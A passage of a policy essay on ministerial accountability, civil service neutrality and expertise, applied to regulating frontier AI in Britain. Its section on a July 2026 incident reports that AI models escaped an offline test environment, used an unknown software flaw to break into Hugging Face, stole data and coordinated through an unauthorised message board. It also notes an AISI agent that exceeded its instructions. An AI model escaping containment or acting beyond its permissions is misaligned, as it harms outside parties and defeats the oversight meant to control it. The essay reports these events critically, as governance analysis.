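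Even if both of those claims hold, it does not follow that the decision-maker must be a minister. Voters can also remove MPs, and parliament can make the judgement itself. In 1990 it banned research on human embryos beyond 14 days of development, as a committee chaired by the philosopher Mary Warnock had recommended. MPs had a free vote, meaning their parties did not tell them how to vote. An official who refuses to allow research on a 15-day embryo is applying a value judgement that MPs made in public.

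Parliament could set a risk threshold for AI, as it set the 14-day limit on embryo research. That limit has lasted for decades, but a threshold for frontier models might need revising within a year, and a minister could do that faster than parliament. It is reasonable to argue that elected people should set the threshold, and that a minister should be able to change it but then have to defend the change in parliament. This would not require the minister to judge each model.

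The minister may also avoid making the judgement. During the Covid pandemic, British ministers often said they were following the science, although scientists could not tell them how much lost schooling a given number of lives was worth. An AI minister could likewise claim to be following AISI's tests. The public could then question the minister, who would shift responsibility to officials.

### Policy, operations and many hands

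The Crichel Down affair shows how easily blame can move between ministers and officials. Before the Second World War, the Air Ministry bought 725 acres at Crichel Down in Dorset for bombing practice. After the war, officials in the Ministry of Agriculture planned to let the land as a single farm and refused to sell it back to the family that had owned part of it. A public inquiry in 1954 criticised the officials severely. The minister, Sir Thomas Dugdale, resigned that July, and for years people cited him as the model of a minister who resigns over his officials' mistakes.

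Dugdale was not a very good model of a minister resigning over his officials' mistakes. I. F. Nicolson argued in *The Mystery of Crichel Down* (1986) that Dugdale had known about the main decisions and approved them. Many of his own party's MPs were also angry about the policy. The more lasting result came from the home secretary, Sir David Maxwell Fyfe, who set out in the Commons debate on Crichel Down when a minister should defend an official. He said a minister must protect an official who followed orders or policy, and should admit and correct an official's minor mistakes. A minister need not defend seriously wrong conduct that he did not know about, but must still tell parliament what happened. These rules kept the minister's duty to answer to parliament but removed most of the pressure to resign.

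Derek Lewis's dismissal took this further. Lewis was a businessman who ran the Prison Service, which became an executive agency in 1993, so he managed the prisons while the home secretary set policy. Prisoners escaped from Whitemoor prison in September 1994 and from Parkhurst in January 1995. Sir John Learmont, a retired general, investigated and found serious failures of management and security. Michael Howard, the home secretary, dismissed Lewis on the day the report came out in October 1995 and told MPs that no policy decision of his own had caused the escapes.

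Lewis replied that Howard had constantly interfered in operations. Learmont's report gave him some support, since it found that the service had sent ministers just over 1,000 documents in 83 working days, about twelve a day. Howard and Lewis also disagreed about whether Howard had threatened to overrule Lewis on the removal of Parkhurst's governor. In a 1997 television interview, Jeremy Paxman asked Howard about this a dozen times without getting a direct answer. Lewis sued over his dismissal, and the Home Office paid him compensation.

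Howard did answer to parliament, in that he reported the failure and said what he would do about it. But he also decided whether the failure counted as policy or operations, and he had an obvious interest in the result. Prison security depends on both policy and operations, because a minister's budget and targets influence what a governor can do.

An AI minister could use the same defence. Suppose the minister sets a sound threshold but also promises companies a verdict within three weeks, and AISI's testers miss a dangerous ability that they would have found in six. The minister could say that the threshold was a matter of policy and the missed ability a matter of operations. To prevent this, the minister and the head of the authority would have to agree in writing beforehand who decides on deadlines and staffing, and publish any later instruction. Policy and operations would still overlap,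 but it would be harder to redraw the boundary between them after an accident.

The dispute between Howard and Lewis involved only two people. In *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980), the American political theorist Dennis Thompson described what he called the problem of many hands. So many officials contribute to a government decision that it is hard, even in principle, to identify who is morally responsible for the outcome. The person at the top is simple to blame but may have had little to do with it. Blaming everyone equally makes no distinction between the official who objected and the one who hid the evidence.

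Thompson preferred to judge each person separately. In his view, officials are responsible for a result if what they did or failed to do helped cause it, and if they were not acting under compulsion or reasonable ignorance. He also warned that a leader who grandly accepts full responsibility can cut an inquiry short.

His test complements ministerial responsibility. Parliament needs one person who must appear and explain a decision, and an investigator then needs to find out what each person did. AI makes the investigator's job harder because some contributors are programs. An engineer may set a task, a colleague may loosen the safeguards for a test, and the model may then choose a method that neither expected.

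### The OpenAI agents and the committee's letter

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed an incident with several of these features. Its models, one of them unreleased, were working in a test environment that was supposed to have no internet access. According to the House Homeland Security Committee Democrats (2026), who wrote to the company on 31 July, the models used a previously unknown flaw in another firm's software to get online. They then broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and datasets, and stole data. Hugging Face had detected and disrupted the intrusion before OpenAI got in touch.

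The Science, Innovation and Technology Committee wrote to Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, about the incident on 4 September. In the letter, published under the House of Commons' heading *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), Chi Onwurah noted that the agents had coordinated through an unauthorised message board. She asked four questions and requested a reply by 18 September.

Three days later Narayan published a written statement, *Artificial intelligence update* (2026). It covered similar incidents at Anthropic and AISI, and was probably in preparation before Onwurah wrote. Narayan said that existing security advice, together with thorough monitoring, would almost certainly have prevented all of them. He did not mention her letter. MPs cannot question a minister when a written statement appears, so in Bovens's terms the forum received an explanation but could not yet respond to it.

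The letter of 18 September came from the science minister, not Narayan. McDonald (2026) answered the second half of Onwurah's letter, which concerned the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a public body that funds ambitious research. He wrote that Narayan would respond separately on AI safety. Neither the committee nor the government appears to have published such a response. Narayan did address parts of the questions in the September statement, a letter to the business committee and a further written statement on 12 October.

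| Onwurah's question | What Narayan had said publicly by mid-October |
|---|---|
| What did the government conclude from the incident? | Existing security measures would almost certainly have prevented it, but controls must improve as models do (Narayan, 7 September) |
| What must companies report, and is that enough? | The government was considering how organisations could identify and report near misses (Narayan, 12 October) |
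| What has it discussed with developers, and does it trust their safety tests? | It had worked with them and the US government to keep AISI's access to models before release, and could not rely solely on the companies (Narayan, 12 October) |
| Are voluntary commitments still enough? | The full range of interventions was under consideration (Narayan, 23 September) |

Narayan answered only the first question. He responded to the others by describing work in progress, and never said whether voluntary commitments were enough. That was the question most clearly within his power, since he could not have stopped OpenAI's test but the government could propose a law. In November, Britain still did not require AI incidents to be reported, as the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee noted in *Guardrails for growth* (2026). When the committee asked about the government's approach in September,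 Narayan enclosed an article he had written for The Times.

The same letter also asked about ARIA, which makes a useful comparison. Matt Clifford, ARIA's chair, had accepted a senior role at Anthropic, and Onwurah saw a clear conflict of interest. He resigned two days after she wrote, saying that he did not want the job to distract from ARIA's work. The press had also covered the appointment, so the letter may not have been decisive. Because the department sponsored ARIA, McDonald was able to explain when officials had learned of the role, what conditions they had agreed and how they would enforce them until Clifford left in November, including through fortnightly reports to the department.

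AISI's own incident is another case where the minister had control. After one of its agents went beyond its instructions, AISI stopped the relevant work, investigated and published the results. Narayan told parliament that the institute was tightening its test environments, so parliament got both an answer and a correction. MPs could reasonably have asked whether ministers should judge a failure in their own institute, especially as Narayan attributed part of it to internet access that AISI had allowed by design.

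The government's reorganisation made the questioning harder. Research Agenda reported that the Commons was due to change the committee's remit on 14 September, four days before the deadline. MPs also need to know who is responsible for a decision before they can hold anyone to account. On 13 October Caroline Dinenage, writing for another committee, asked a culture minister which minister was now responsible for AI and copyright (House of Commons, *AI and copyright*, 2026).

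On the same day the business committee heard former OpenAI and Anthropic employees describe the safety concerns that had led them to leave, and put their evidence to representatives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta (UK Parliament's *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks*, 2026). The government's witnesses were AISI's director, the Cabinet Office's permanent secretary and a director general from the business department, with no minister among them (UK Parliament's *AI adoption, safety and governance*, 2026). These officials knew more about testing than any minister would, but they could not say whether the government ought to legislate.

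In the United States, members of Congress wrote to OpenAI directly. Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman, called the reply he got on 31 August insufficient. The company had not released the logs he wanted, though he thought its answers revealed significant security errors, including a badly isolated test environment. *A Republican senator is now investigating OpenAI over the Hugging Face incident* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that Senator Josh Hawley sent 16 questions and called it reckless that testing had continued after OpenAI detected the behaviour. Hawley's point matters under Thompson's test, because anyone who knew about the behaviour and let the testing continue could no longer plead ignorance.

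The Americans learned more about the company's conduct than Onwurah did, although a letter from one member of Congress does not oblige a company to reply fully. They could also propose laws for companies based in their own country. Two days after OpenAI's disclosure, two members introduced an AI Kill Switch Act that would let federal officials intervene in an emergency, according to UVA Darden's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Shows Why Rapid Disclosure Matters for AI Governance* (2026). The article also quotes a Darden academic who feared that badly designed rules could discourage companies from reporting incidents voluntarily. That is a serious concern while governments depend on companies to tell them what went wrong. A legal duty to report would reduce this dependence, but only if the penalty for hiding an incident were clearly worse than the penalty for having one.

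Questions in the British Parliament did produce some openness. In January 2026 Narayan refused to say whether AISI had tested the newest models from OpenAI and three other companies before release, saying the government did not give a running commentary (Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). In October he volunteered that AISI was testing Google's Gemini 4 Argon. The prime minister promised to publish AISI's November letter on the same day that he quoted it to MPs, one day after he received it, according to the transcript in Byrne (2026), *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*.

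MPs did not learn from any of this why OpenAI's test environment had failed or who had decided to run the test. Narayan had not approved the test and had no right to demand the logs, so MPs had no decision of his to examine. If he had held a legal power over such tests, he would have had to explain how he had used it. He could still have called the details an operational matter for AISI, as Howard did with the prisons, and Onwurah would then have needed the written record of who decided what.

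## A permanent and politically neutral civil service

A record of who decided what is only useful if officials are willing to put unwelcome advice in it. It also helps if some of them are still in post after the minister who ignored the advice has left. People often describe British officials as permanent, neutral and appointed on merit. These are separate properties, and a government can have any of them without the others.

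### Three properties with separate histories

Officials are appointed on merit if they win their jobs by ability, and permanent if they keep them when governments change. They are politically neutral if they work equally hard for ministers of any party and keep personal politics out of the work. Officials can have some of these qualities without the others. A Treasury clerk in 1840 usually had a job for life but owed it to a politician's favour. A French official in a minister's private office has normally passed a very hard examination and can return to the civil service later, but while there works for the minister's political success. Several thousand senior American officials won their posts on merit but, since June 2026, can be dismissed at will.

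Britain's permanent, politically neutral civil service goes back to the *Report on the Organisation of the Permanent Civil Service* (1854), by Sir Stafford Northcote, a future chancellor, and Sir Charles Trevelyan, the Treasury's senior official. According to the historian Ellis, Trevelyan later recalled that the European revolutions of 1848 "gave us a shake". He and Northcote complained that patronage attracted "the indolent or incapable", and proposed competitive examinations and promotion by ability instead of seniority. Ministers set up a Civil Service Commission in 1855, but examinations did not become the main way into the service until 15 years later, according to the UK Civil Service's *Timeless values in an age of change* (2015).

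Northcote and Trevelyan were therefore mainly reformers of recruitment. Officials were already permanent, and their neutrality owed more to rules that kept them out of party politics than to the two men. Officials who collected certain taxes could not even vote between 1782 and 1868. But the two men did want officials to be subordinate to ministers, yet independent and able enough to "advise, assist, and, to some extent, influence" them.

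The German sociologist Max Weber developed a general theory of such arrangements in *Economy and Society*, published after his death in 1920. He contrasted bureaucracy with older systems in which a ruler gave offices to favourites or let people treat an office as private income. In a bureaucracy, officials get their posts through qualifications, follow written rules, keep files, and can expect a salary and a career. In *Politics as a Vocation* (1919), Weber added a duty close to neutrality. Officials who think an order is wrong should object, but if their superior insists, they should carry it out as conscientiously as if they agreed. He also warned that a minister among trained officials is an amateur among experts, who can protect their advantage by keeping what they know to themselves, and this would be a serious problem for a minister for AI safety.

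The usual modern term, "neutral competence", comes from the American political scientist Herbert Kaufman. In *Emerging Conflicts in the Doctrines of Public Administration* (1956) he defined it as doing the work of government expertly and by explicit, objective standards, without regard to personal, party or other loyalties. Kaufman thought Americans had pursued it alongside representative government and strong leadership by the president, and he expected the three to conflict. A service that insists on its own standards is harder for a president to lead. Because his definition covers personal as well as party loyalties, a model tester who favoured a former employer would breach it, as would one who favoured the government.

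### Whether officials can stay out of policy

In 1883, two years after a disappointed office-seeker shot President James Garfield, Congress passed the Pendleton Act, under which the federal government began to fill jobs on merit. Woodrow Wilson, then an academic and later president, supplied a theory for this in *The Study of Administration* (1887). He argued that politics sets the tasks for administration, which is a field of business that politicians should not manipulate. In his view, this separation allowed Americans to learn from monarchies such as Prussia without adopting their politics, just as he could copy a murderous man's clever way of sharpening a knife without copying his intention to murder.

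In *Bureaucrats and Politicians in Western Democracies* (1981), Joel Aberbach, Robert Putnam and Bert Rockman tested the idea that politicians make policy and officials merely carry it out. Their team interviewed about 700 senior officials and 600 politicians in the United States and six European countries, and found that both groups made policy. Politicians brought energy and spoke for broad, unorganised groups of people, while officials brought technical knowledge and worked out settlements among organised interests. The two roles had come closest to merging in Washington.

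That pattern would matter a good deal in an AI safety authority. The organised interests would be a handful of very rich companies, and officials would talk to them every week. Hardly anyone who might suffer from a dangerous model would meet the authority's staff. A minister who represents a constituency and receives letters from the public would hear from more of those people, which is a reason to have a political head even if voters don't punish mistakes at the next election.

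Wilson's separation survives as a set of limits on interference. The minister may choose the aims, and may reject advice as long as it is clear who rejected it. The minister should not pick testers for their politics or alter their findings. Officials may try to change the minister's mind, but should then accept the decision. For example, a minister could decide that the public should accept a 1 in 1,000 annual risk of catastrophe from a model, but could not tell testers who had estimated 1 in 100 to report 1 in 1,000. Real cases will be less clear, since testers make value judgements too.

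### Who leaves after an election

The more influence officials have over policy, the stronger the case for letting a new government choose some of them. Countries differ widely in how many officials a new government can appoint.

| | Britain | United States | France |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who changes with the government | Ministers and usually rather more than a hundred special advisers | About 4,000 political appointees, of whom roughly 1,300 need the Senate's approval | Ministers, their private offices, and those senior directors whom the new government wants to replace |
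| Where they go | Advisers lose their jobs | Most leave government | Career officials move to another public post |
| Likely head of an AI testing division | A career official | A career official or an appointee | A career official whom the government could move |

Britain's special advisers are temporary political staff in a civil service of more than half a million people. They do not run divisions, whereas American political appointees do, often several levels below the head of a department. The French system is between the two. Each minister has a private office, or *cabinet*, which recent governments have limited to ten to fifteen members for a senior minister. Many of them are career officials on loan. The government can also replace several hundred top officials at its discretion, including the directors who run ministries' main divisions, but they remain civil servants. German ministers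 can similarly send their most senior officials into paid temporary retirement without giving a reason.

The American version would be awkward for an AI safety authority. Its head and some heads of division would leave together after a presidential election, and posts that need the Senate's approval can stay empty for months, while companies may release several new frontier models. The French version gives a minister trusted people who understand the subject and who do not become unemployed when the minister leaves office. But a strong *cabinet* can come between the minister and the division heads, so that the minister hears the testers' findings only after a political adviser has summarised them.

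### Schedule Policy/Career

The United States is making some of its career officials easier to dismiss. In October 2020 President Trump created Schedule F, a class of federal job without the usual protection against dismissal. President Biden abolished it in 2021. Trump restored it under the name Schedule Policy/Career on the first day of his second term, and in June 2026 he moved the first positions into it.

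The change affects about 8,000 employees in more than 4,800 positions, according to *Inside the Implementation of Schedule Policy/Career* (Bednar, 2026). The government had originally estimated 50,000 employees. About 97% of the positions are at or above GS-15, the top grade of the main federal pay scale. Bednar, a law professor who opposes the change, suspects that the administration began with a small and mostly senior group because it would be easier to defend in court, and expects it to add more employees later. The list already extends beyond managers to epidemiologists, physicians and other scientists at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the main public health agency.

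Most career employees can appeal against dismissal to the Merit Systems Protection Board, an independent tribunal, but people in the new schedule cannot. They also lose access to the independent office that investigates complaints of retaliation against whistleblowers. The Office of Personnel Management (OPM), the government's human resources department, explained in a statement on the rule that agencies themselves will enforce the ban on retaliation for these employees. An official who thought she had lost her post for warning about an AI model would therefore have to take her complaint to the agency that had dismissed her. OPM (2026) also issued a model policy against retaliation.

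The White House's *Implementing Schedule Policy/Career in the Excepted Service* (2026) cites surveys in which barely two-fifths of federal supervisors thought they could remove someone for serious misconduct, and only a quarter thought they could remove a serious underperformer. The order says that agencies will still fill the posts on merit and not by party. The administration argues mainly on democratic grounds that an elected president cannot carry out a programme through officials who obstruct it and are nearly impossible to dismiss. It wants to keep merit and reduce permanence. Critics answer that neutrality will be lost too, because an official whom a president can dismiss without an appeal has every reason to agree with the president.

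Federal law already exempts posts of a "policy-determining, policy-making, or policy-advocating character" from the normal civil service protections. The administration reads this phrase broadly, to include people who view, circulate or work with draft regulations and other unpublished proposals, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Schedule Policy/Career* (2026). On that reading, nearly everyone in an AI safety authority would hold a policy job, including the person who runs the virus tests, because the authority would turn the results into rules.

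Unions and campaign groups are challenging the schedule. Two of the groups renewed their suit three weeks after the June order, according to *Nonprofit groups file amended complaint in suit to preserve merit-based civil service* (Protect Democracy, 2026), but no court appears to have ruled on the schedule itself by early December. In a related case in October, Judge Jesse Furman rejected the administration's claim that the constitution lets the president dismiss career staff whatever the civil service laws provide. He said that accepting it would "unsettle the very equilibrium of this nation's constitutional system" (Wagner, 2026, in Government Executive). Chuzi (2026), a lawyer for dismissed employees, argues in *Article II firings don't erase federal employees' civil service protections* that the ruling matters for others who received similar dismissal letters. It would not necessarily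 help people in the new schedule, because there the government relies on an exemption that Congress wrote.

Whatever the courts decide, job protection is not very secure when one president removes it, the next restores it and the one after removes it again. A government that wants permanent staff in an AI safety authority should set their status in law, and that law should state whether testers hold policy jobs.

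### What the measurements show

Four well-known studies have measured how these properties affect the work of government. None covered a technology regulator, so the results need some interpretation before they can be applied to one.

Evans and Rauch (1999), in *Bureaucracy and Growth*, asked 126 experts about the structure of the main economic agencies in 35 developing countries, including how officials got their jobs and what careers they could expect. They combined the answers in a "Weberianness Scale". Earlier researchers had used business consultants' ratings of government quality, which were suspect because the consultants knew which economies were doing well. Countries with higher scores on the scale grew faster between 1970 and 1990, even after allowing for initial income and education. Later work with the same data suggested that recruitment on merit mattered more than career stability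 for how well a bureaucracy performed. Cornell, Knutsen and Teorell (2020), in an article with the same title, questioned how general the link with growth is.

This study provides little evidence about neutrality, and its sample of 35 countries is too small to rule out other explanations. The mechanism it proposes is more useful for an AI regulator. Evans and Rauch argue that a long and rewarding career makes a quick corrupt gain less attractive because the official has more to lose. A tester who expects twenty more years in public service has less reason to please a company than one who hopes to join it next year.

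David Lewis studied the choice between a political and a career head more directly in *Testing Pendleton's Premise* (2007). He used the scores that President George W. Bush's budget office gave to federal programmes. Examiners and agencies answered 25 to 30 yes-or-no questions about each programme's purpose, planning, management and results, producing a score from 0 to 100 in which results counted for half. The first three rounds covered 616 programmes. Lewis compared the scores with the backgrounds of the programmes' 242 managers, about three-quarters of whom were political appointees, according to a summary on the political science site Good Authority.

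Programmes under appointees scored systematically lower than those under career managers. The appointees were better educated and had more varied careers, but neither was associated with higher scores. Programmes did score higher when their managers had experience in the same bureau or had been in the job longer. *The Consequences of Presidential Patronage for Federal Agency Performance* (Gallo and Lewis, 2012) later examined 1,016 programmes and found that appointees from the president's campaign or party did worse than both other appointees and career managers.

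These scores have weaknesses. The budget office works for the president, and a president may send appointees to programmes that are already in trouble. Lewis's *Web Appendix for "Testing Pendleton's Premise"* discusses this and the possibility that some appointees want their programmes to fail. *Administrative Reform, Political Ideology, and Bureaucratic Effort* (Lavertu, Lewis and Moynihan, 2012) examines whether agencies at odds with the president put a different amount of effort into the scoring exercise. Random errors are less of a worry, since they would tend to hide a difference between managers rather than create one.

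Lewis's results support appointing a career official as head of testing at an AI safety authority, but how strongly depends on how long experience in the authority stays useful. Someone who has run a farm loan programme for ten years knows nearly everything about it, while someone who tested models in 2023 knows how the authority works but has had to relearn much of the technical subject.

Lewis also describes research that found American state governments' most accurate economic forecasts came from agencies that mixed the two kinds of official, with either an appointed director over career staff or a career director over staff without job protection. Agencies with only one kind did worse. Forecasting is a fairly good analogy for estimating a model's risk, because both require honest figures that a politician may not like. A minister over career testers would match the first of the two successful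 arrangements.

The best evidence on what happens when staff change with the party comes from Brazil. In *Political Turnover, Bureaucratic Turnover, and the Quality of Public Services*, Mitra Akhtari, Diana Moreira and Laura Trucco (2022) compared towns where the mayor's party narrowly lost an election with towns where it narrowly won. Because these elections were close, the two groups should have been alike in most other ways, so later differences were probably due to the change of party. In the towns that changed party, municipal schools had many more new head teachers and teachers, and pupils' test scores fell by 0.05 to 0.08 standard deviations, enough to move an average pupil to about the 47th or 48th percentile. Scores did not fall this way in schools that the mayor did not control.

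The effect on pupils was small, but it followed from an election alone, without any finding that the old staff were bad at their jobs. An AI safety authority might suffer more, because it would have perhaps a hundred technical staff, who would be hard to replace. But new Brazilian mayors gave out school jobs partly as patronage, and a government that replaced testers with equally good ones would do less harm.

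Keeping officials when the government changes also has a drawback. In *Ideology and Performance in Public Organizations* (2023), Jörg Spenkuch, Edoardo Teso and Guo Xu matched US federal personnel records from 1997 to 2019 with voter registrations. Political appointees changed with presidents but career officials did not, so at any time many career officials belonged to the party out of power. The researchers then followed individual procurement officers, who manage government contracts, through changes of president. When the other party held the White House, the same officer's contracts had more delays and cost overruns about 8% larger than usual. The most likely explanation seems to be low morale, since people put less effort into a mission they do not believe in.

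This is the most uncomfortable result for believers in a neutral service, because it means that officials' effort is not completely neutral. Many people join AISI because they worry about AI. If a new government decided that most of those worries were exaggerated, the testers might follow the rules but work with less energy, which would be harder to detect than a late contract. Nobody has measured both this effect and the effect of replacing staff in the same organisation, but 8% larger overruns look tolerable compared with losing a testing team in the middle of its work.

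### Comparable tests and candid advice

Permanent staff would help an AI safety authority most by keeping its tests comparable. Suppose its cyber test has 200 tasks, and in spring a model solves 60 of them, or 30%. After an election, a new team replaces half the tasks with ones it thinks are more realistic, and in autumn another model solves 120, or 60%. The score has doubled, but the models may differ by much less. If the spring model solves 100 tasks on the new version, or 50%, only 10 of the 30 percentage points come from the better model, and the other 20 come from easier tasks.

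The rerun is possible only if the authority still has access to the old model and someone remembers how the team ran the first test. Permanent staff are more likely to have both. They can also explain why their predecessors dropped a task, for example because its answer had leaked onto the internet, where a model could learn it. Without permanent staff, a government could leave a risk threshold unchanged on paper but weaken it by appointing a team that wrote different tests.

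Job security also makes officials' good news more reliable. Suppose that one model in ten is dangerous and that officials always report a safe model as safe. Secure officials miss 5% of the dangerous models. Officials who fear for their jobs also keep quiet about some of the dangers they notice, so they report 40% of the dangerous models as safe. For every 1,000 models, secure officials would report 905 as safe, of which 5 (about 0.6%) were dangerous. Frightened officials would report 940 as safe, of which 40 (about 4.3%) were dangerous. With the limit set at a 1% chance of danger, a report of "safe" would justify releasing a model only if it came from secure officials. A minister who can dismiss testers at will may therefore know less about which models are dangerous than one who cannot.

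Governments sometimes punish officials for unwelcome statistics. In August 2025 President Trump dismissed Erika McEntarfer, the head of the Bureau of Labor Statistics, hours after the bureau published weak employment figures, which he called rigged. As a presidential appointee, she had no civil service protection. The career statisticians who had produced the figures kept their jobs, and the bureau continued to publish statistics.

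Permanence does not guarantee honesty. The officials in the Crichel Down affair had secure jobs and still misled people. Someone who cannot be dismissed may still want a promotion, and British officials traditionally give advice in private, where nobody else can judge how candid it is. AISI's November letter to Andy Burnham was frank about the limits of current safety techniques, and others could see this because the letter was published.

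### The charge of inertia

Politicians of several parties and countries have complained that permanent officials are slow or obstructive. Dominic Raab, who resigned as Britain's deputy prime minister in 2023 after an inquiry into his treatment of officials, blamed a "very small minority of very activist civil servants" for blocking reforms (PoliticsHome, 2024). Trump's allies made the same accusation about his first term, according to E&E News' *Trump rule aims to ease firings of feds who 'thwart' him*. People often confuse the complaint that officials resist decisions they disagree with and the complaint that they are slow whatever the decision.

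The procurement study gives some support to critics who say officials resist ministers, but the lower morale it found is much less serious than sabotage. Defenders of the permanent service can also answer, with Weber, that an official who objects and then obeys is doing the job properly, and that a minister may easily mistake the objection for obstruction. AISI has accepted political direction before. When ministers renamed it, they also said it would not work on bias or freedom of speech, and the institute carried on under its new instructions.

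Permanent officials can move fast when ministers are clear about what they want. The British government announced its scheme to pay the wages of workers idled by Covid on 20 March 2020, and the tax authority opened it to claims on 20 April. Staff who already knew the payroll system were able to build it in a month, and newcomers would probably have taken longer. Permanent officials also change posts more often than their name suggests, as the turnover of department heads since the 2024 election shows. This turnover weakens the objection that they resist change, but also the claim that they provide continuity.

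The American complaint that poor performers are hard to dismiss has a narrower remedy than Schedule Policy/Career. The survey figures in Trump's order measure what supervisors believe they can do, and much of the difficulty may come from slow procedures that discourage managers from trying. A law could set short deadlines for dismissal and appeal while keeping the independent tribunal. An AI safety authority could then remove a bad tester within a few weeks, and a good tester dismissed over an unwelcome finding could still appeal to the tribunal.

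The hardest part of the charge to answer concerns methods. People who spent two years building a test have a stake in it and will find reasons to keep using it after models have outgrown it. Evans and Rauch themselves noted that decisions by fixed rules, a normal feature of bureaucracy, might cause "organizational sclerosis" if taken too far. New ministers would not solve this, because few could tell an outdated test from a good one. A better safeguard would be to give every test an expiry date, perhaps six months away, after which the team would have to justify it to outside specialists or retire it. The team could keep running a retired test for comparison, but no company could use a good score on it to win approval for a release.

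## Technical expertise and the speed of change

An expiry date helps only if someone in the authority can see that a test has gone out of date. The companies know their own models best and could tell the authority, but they would gain from a lenient answer. Expertise in a regulator therefore means being able to check a company's claims without relying on the company, which even an authority with many clever staff may be unable to do.

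The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, let Boeing employees do much of the certification of Boeing's aircraft, partly because it had too few engineers to do everything itself. Boeing's new 737 MAX had software that could push the plane's nose down based on a single sensor's reading, and two crashes, in October 2018 and March 2019, killed 346 people. The Joint Authorities Technical Review, a panel of aviation regulators from several countries, concluded in 2019 that the FAA had known too little about the software to judge independently how Boeing proposed to certify it. The FAA had good engineers, but they lacked information about the software, which Boeing controlled.

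An AI regulator would need access to unreleased models as well as skill. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, credited AISI with finding dozens of vulnerabilities in models before release, but warned that its access to unreleased models had been under threat. Without that access, AISI would probably lose some of its skill too, because its testers would learn only the weaknesses of older models.

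### The generalist tradition

British government has traditionally preferred generalist officials, capable people with good degrees in almost any subject who move from post to post and learn each one on the job. The early civil service examinations tested what universities taught, mainly classics and mathematics, on the theory that whoever did best at those would do well at anything. Sir Warren Fisher, who led the civil service between the world wars, told a royal commission around 1930 that the permanent head of a department should not be an expert. He thought the head should be the minister's general adviser and manage the department, with experts available at lower levels.

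In 1966 Harold Wilson's government asked a committee under Lord Fulton, a university vice-chancellor, to review the civil service. In its report, *The Civil Service* (1968), the committee attacked "the philosophy of the amateur". It complained that administrators changed jobs too often to master any subject, and that scientists and engineers lacked the authority and career prospects they deserved. Many departments kept the two groups in parallel hierarchies, in which engineers advised on the technical side of a project while administrators controlled policy and money. The committee wanted a single grading structure, more training, more recruitment in mid-career and a preference for graduates with relevant degrees.

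Wilson accepted most of the recommendations but not the preference for relevant degrees. A Civil Service College opened in 1970, and the government merged only some of the separate grades, mostly near the top. One member of the committee, Lord Simey, thought the report's opening attack on the civil service was unfair.

Generalists still seem to be overrepresented in senior civil service posts. According to the Institute for Government's *Whitehall Monitor 2026* (2026), the policy profession, where generalists usually work, contains 6.9% of civil servants but 26% of senior ones. Some of its members surely have technical training, so this is only an indication. The digital and data profession has grown faster than any other, by 152% since 2016.

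Generalists know how a law gets through parliament and what a minister will have to defend, and they may notice when two specialists are answering different questions. An AI safety authority would need some of them, especially to write rules. It should avoid the arrangement Fulton described, in which testers hand their findings to an administrator who cannot judge them and who then writes the advice. The case lead for each model, who takes every team's findings to the board, would have to be able to read a test report and ask what it left out.

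For a year, the British government did roughly what Fulton wanted at the top of AI policy. Jade Leung, AISI's chief technology officer, became the prime minister's AI adviser in August 2025. She split her time between the two jobs and reported directly to the prime minister and the technology secretary, according to Markson (2025), in *PM picks former OpenAI exec as new AI adviser*. A specialist had the authority and could advise ministers without an intermediary, but the arrangement depended on one person.

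### Why officials learn a difficult subject

Fulton treated expertise mainly as something a government recruits or teaches. Two American political scientists, Sean Gailmard and John Patty, asked why officials would make the effort to acquire it. Their model, in *Slackers and Zealots* (2007), can be set out in five steps:

1. Learning a policy subject takes effort, and much of the knowledge is worth little to other employers.
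2. The government cannot simply pay for that effort, because it has fixed pay scales and cannot easily see who has really learned the subject.
3. Officials differ. "Zealots" care about the policy itself, while "slackers" care about pay and a quiet life.
4. Slackers do not make the effort. Zealots make it if they expect to use what they learn, which requires that they keep their posts and that their decisions count.
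5. A legislature that wants experts therefore has to offer secure posts and real discretion over policy. It also has to accept that the zealots will sometimes use their discretion in ways it dislikes.

An invented example shows how job security and discretion together give an official reason to learn a subject. Suppose that learning it takes 10 units of effort, and that each year in which her findings settle the decision is worth 4 units to her. In a secure post with full discretion, five years are worth 20 units, so she learns the subject. If she has an even chance of losing the post at the end of each year, the five years are worth 4 + 2 + 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 = 7.75, so she does not. If the post is secure but the minister follows her findings in only two of the five years, they are worth 8, and again she does not.

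AI adds a difficulty that Gailmard and Patty did not consider. If half the value of what an official has learned disappears each year because AI models have changed, the total is again 7.75, even with complete job security and full discretion. An authority could respond by making it easier for testers to learn, for example by giving them paid research time and early access to new models.

In the model, officials who only advise a minister can become experts, but they have less reason to, and the reason weakens each time the minister ignores them. A minister who often overrules good advice may later receive worse advice without knowing why. But if the minister nearly always follows their advice, officials have much the same influence as a legal power would give them. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (1997), by the economists Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole, makes this point by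 distinguishing the right to decide from actual control over the decision. A superior who knows little tends to approve what an informed subordinate proposes.

AISI does not fit Gailmard and Patty's model well, because its staff are experts despite having no regulatory powers. One likely reason is that the first assumption fails. Other employers highly value knowledge of how to test a frontier model, so an official would want it even if ministers never listened. AISI's staff also have another kind of discretion, because they design the tests and publish research, and companies can repair the weaknesses they find without waiting for a minister. However, their knowledge makes them easy to poach. The model addresses how to get officials to acquire expertise, but an AI authority is more likely to struggle to keep officials who already have it.

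### How fast the subject changes

METR, an American non-profit that tests AI models, produces the best-known measure of the pace of AI. It gives a model software tasks and records how long each one takes a skilled human. The model's time horizon is the length of task, in human time, at which it succeeds half the time. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) reported that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months, and that public models had reached time horizons of up to 27 hours on a new and harder set of tasks.

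At that rate the horizon grows by a factor of 2^(*t*/3.6) in *t* months, or about threefold in six months and about tenfold in a year. The table lists some ordinary government timescales for comparison.

| Step | Time taken | Growth in time horizon meanwhile |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency regulations under an existing law | Days | Almost none |
| One of METR's evaluations, at the longer end | Two weeks | 1.1 times |
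| Recruiting a specialist, from advertisement to first day | Four months (an assumption) | 2.2 times |
| Average term of a technology secretary, 2023 to 2026 | 14 months | 15 times |
| Online Safety Act, from royal assent to the first main duties | 17 months | 26 times |

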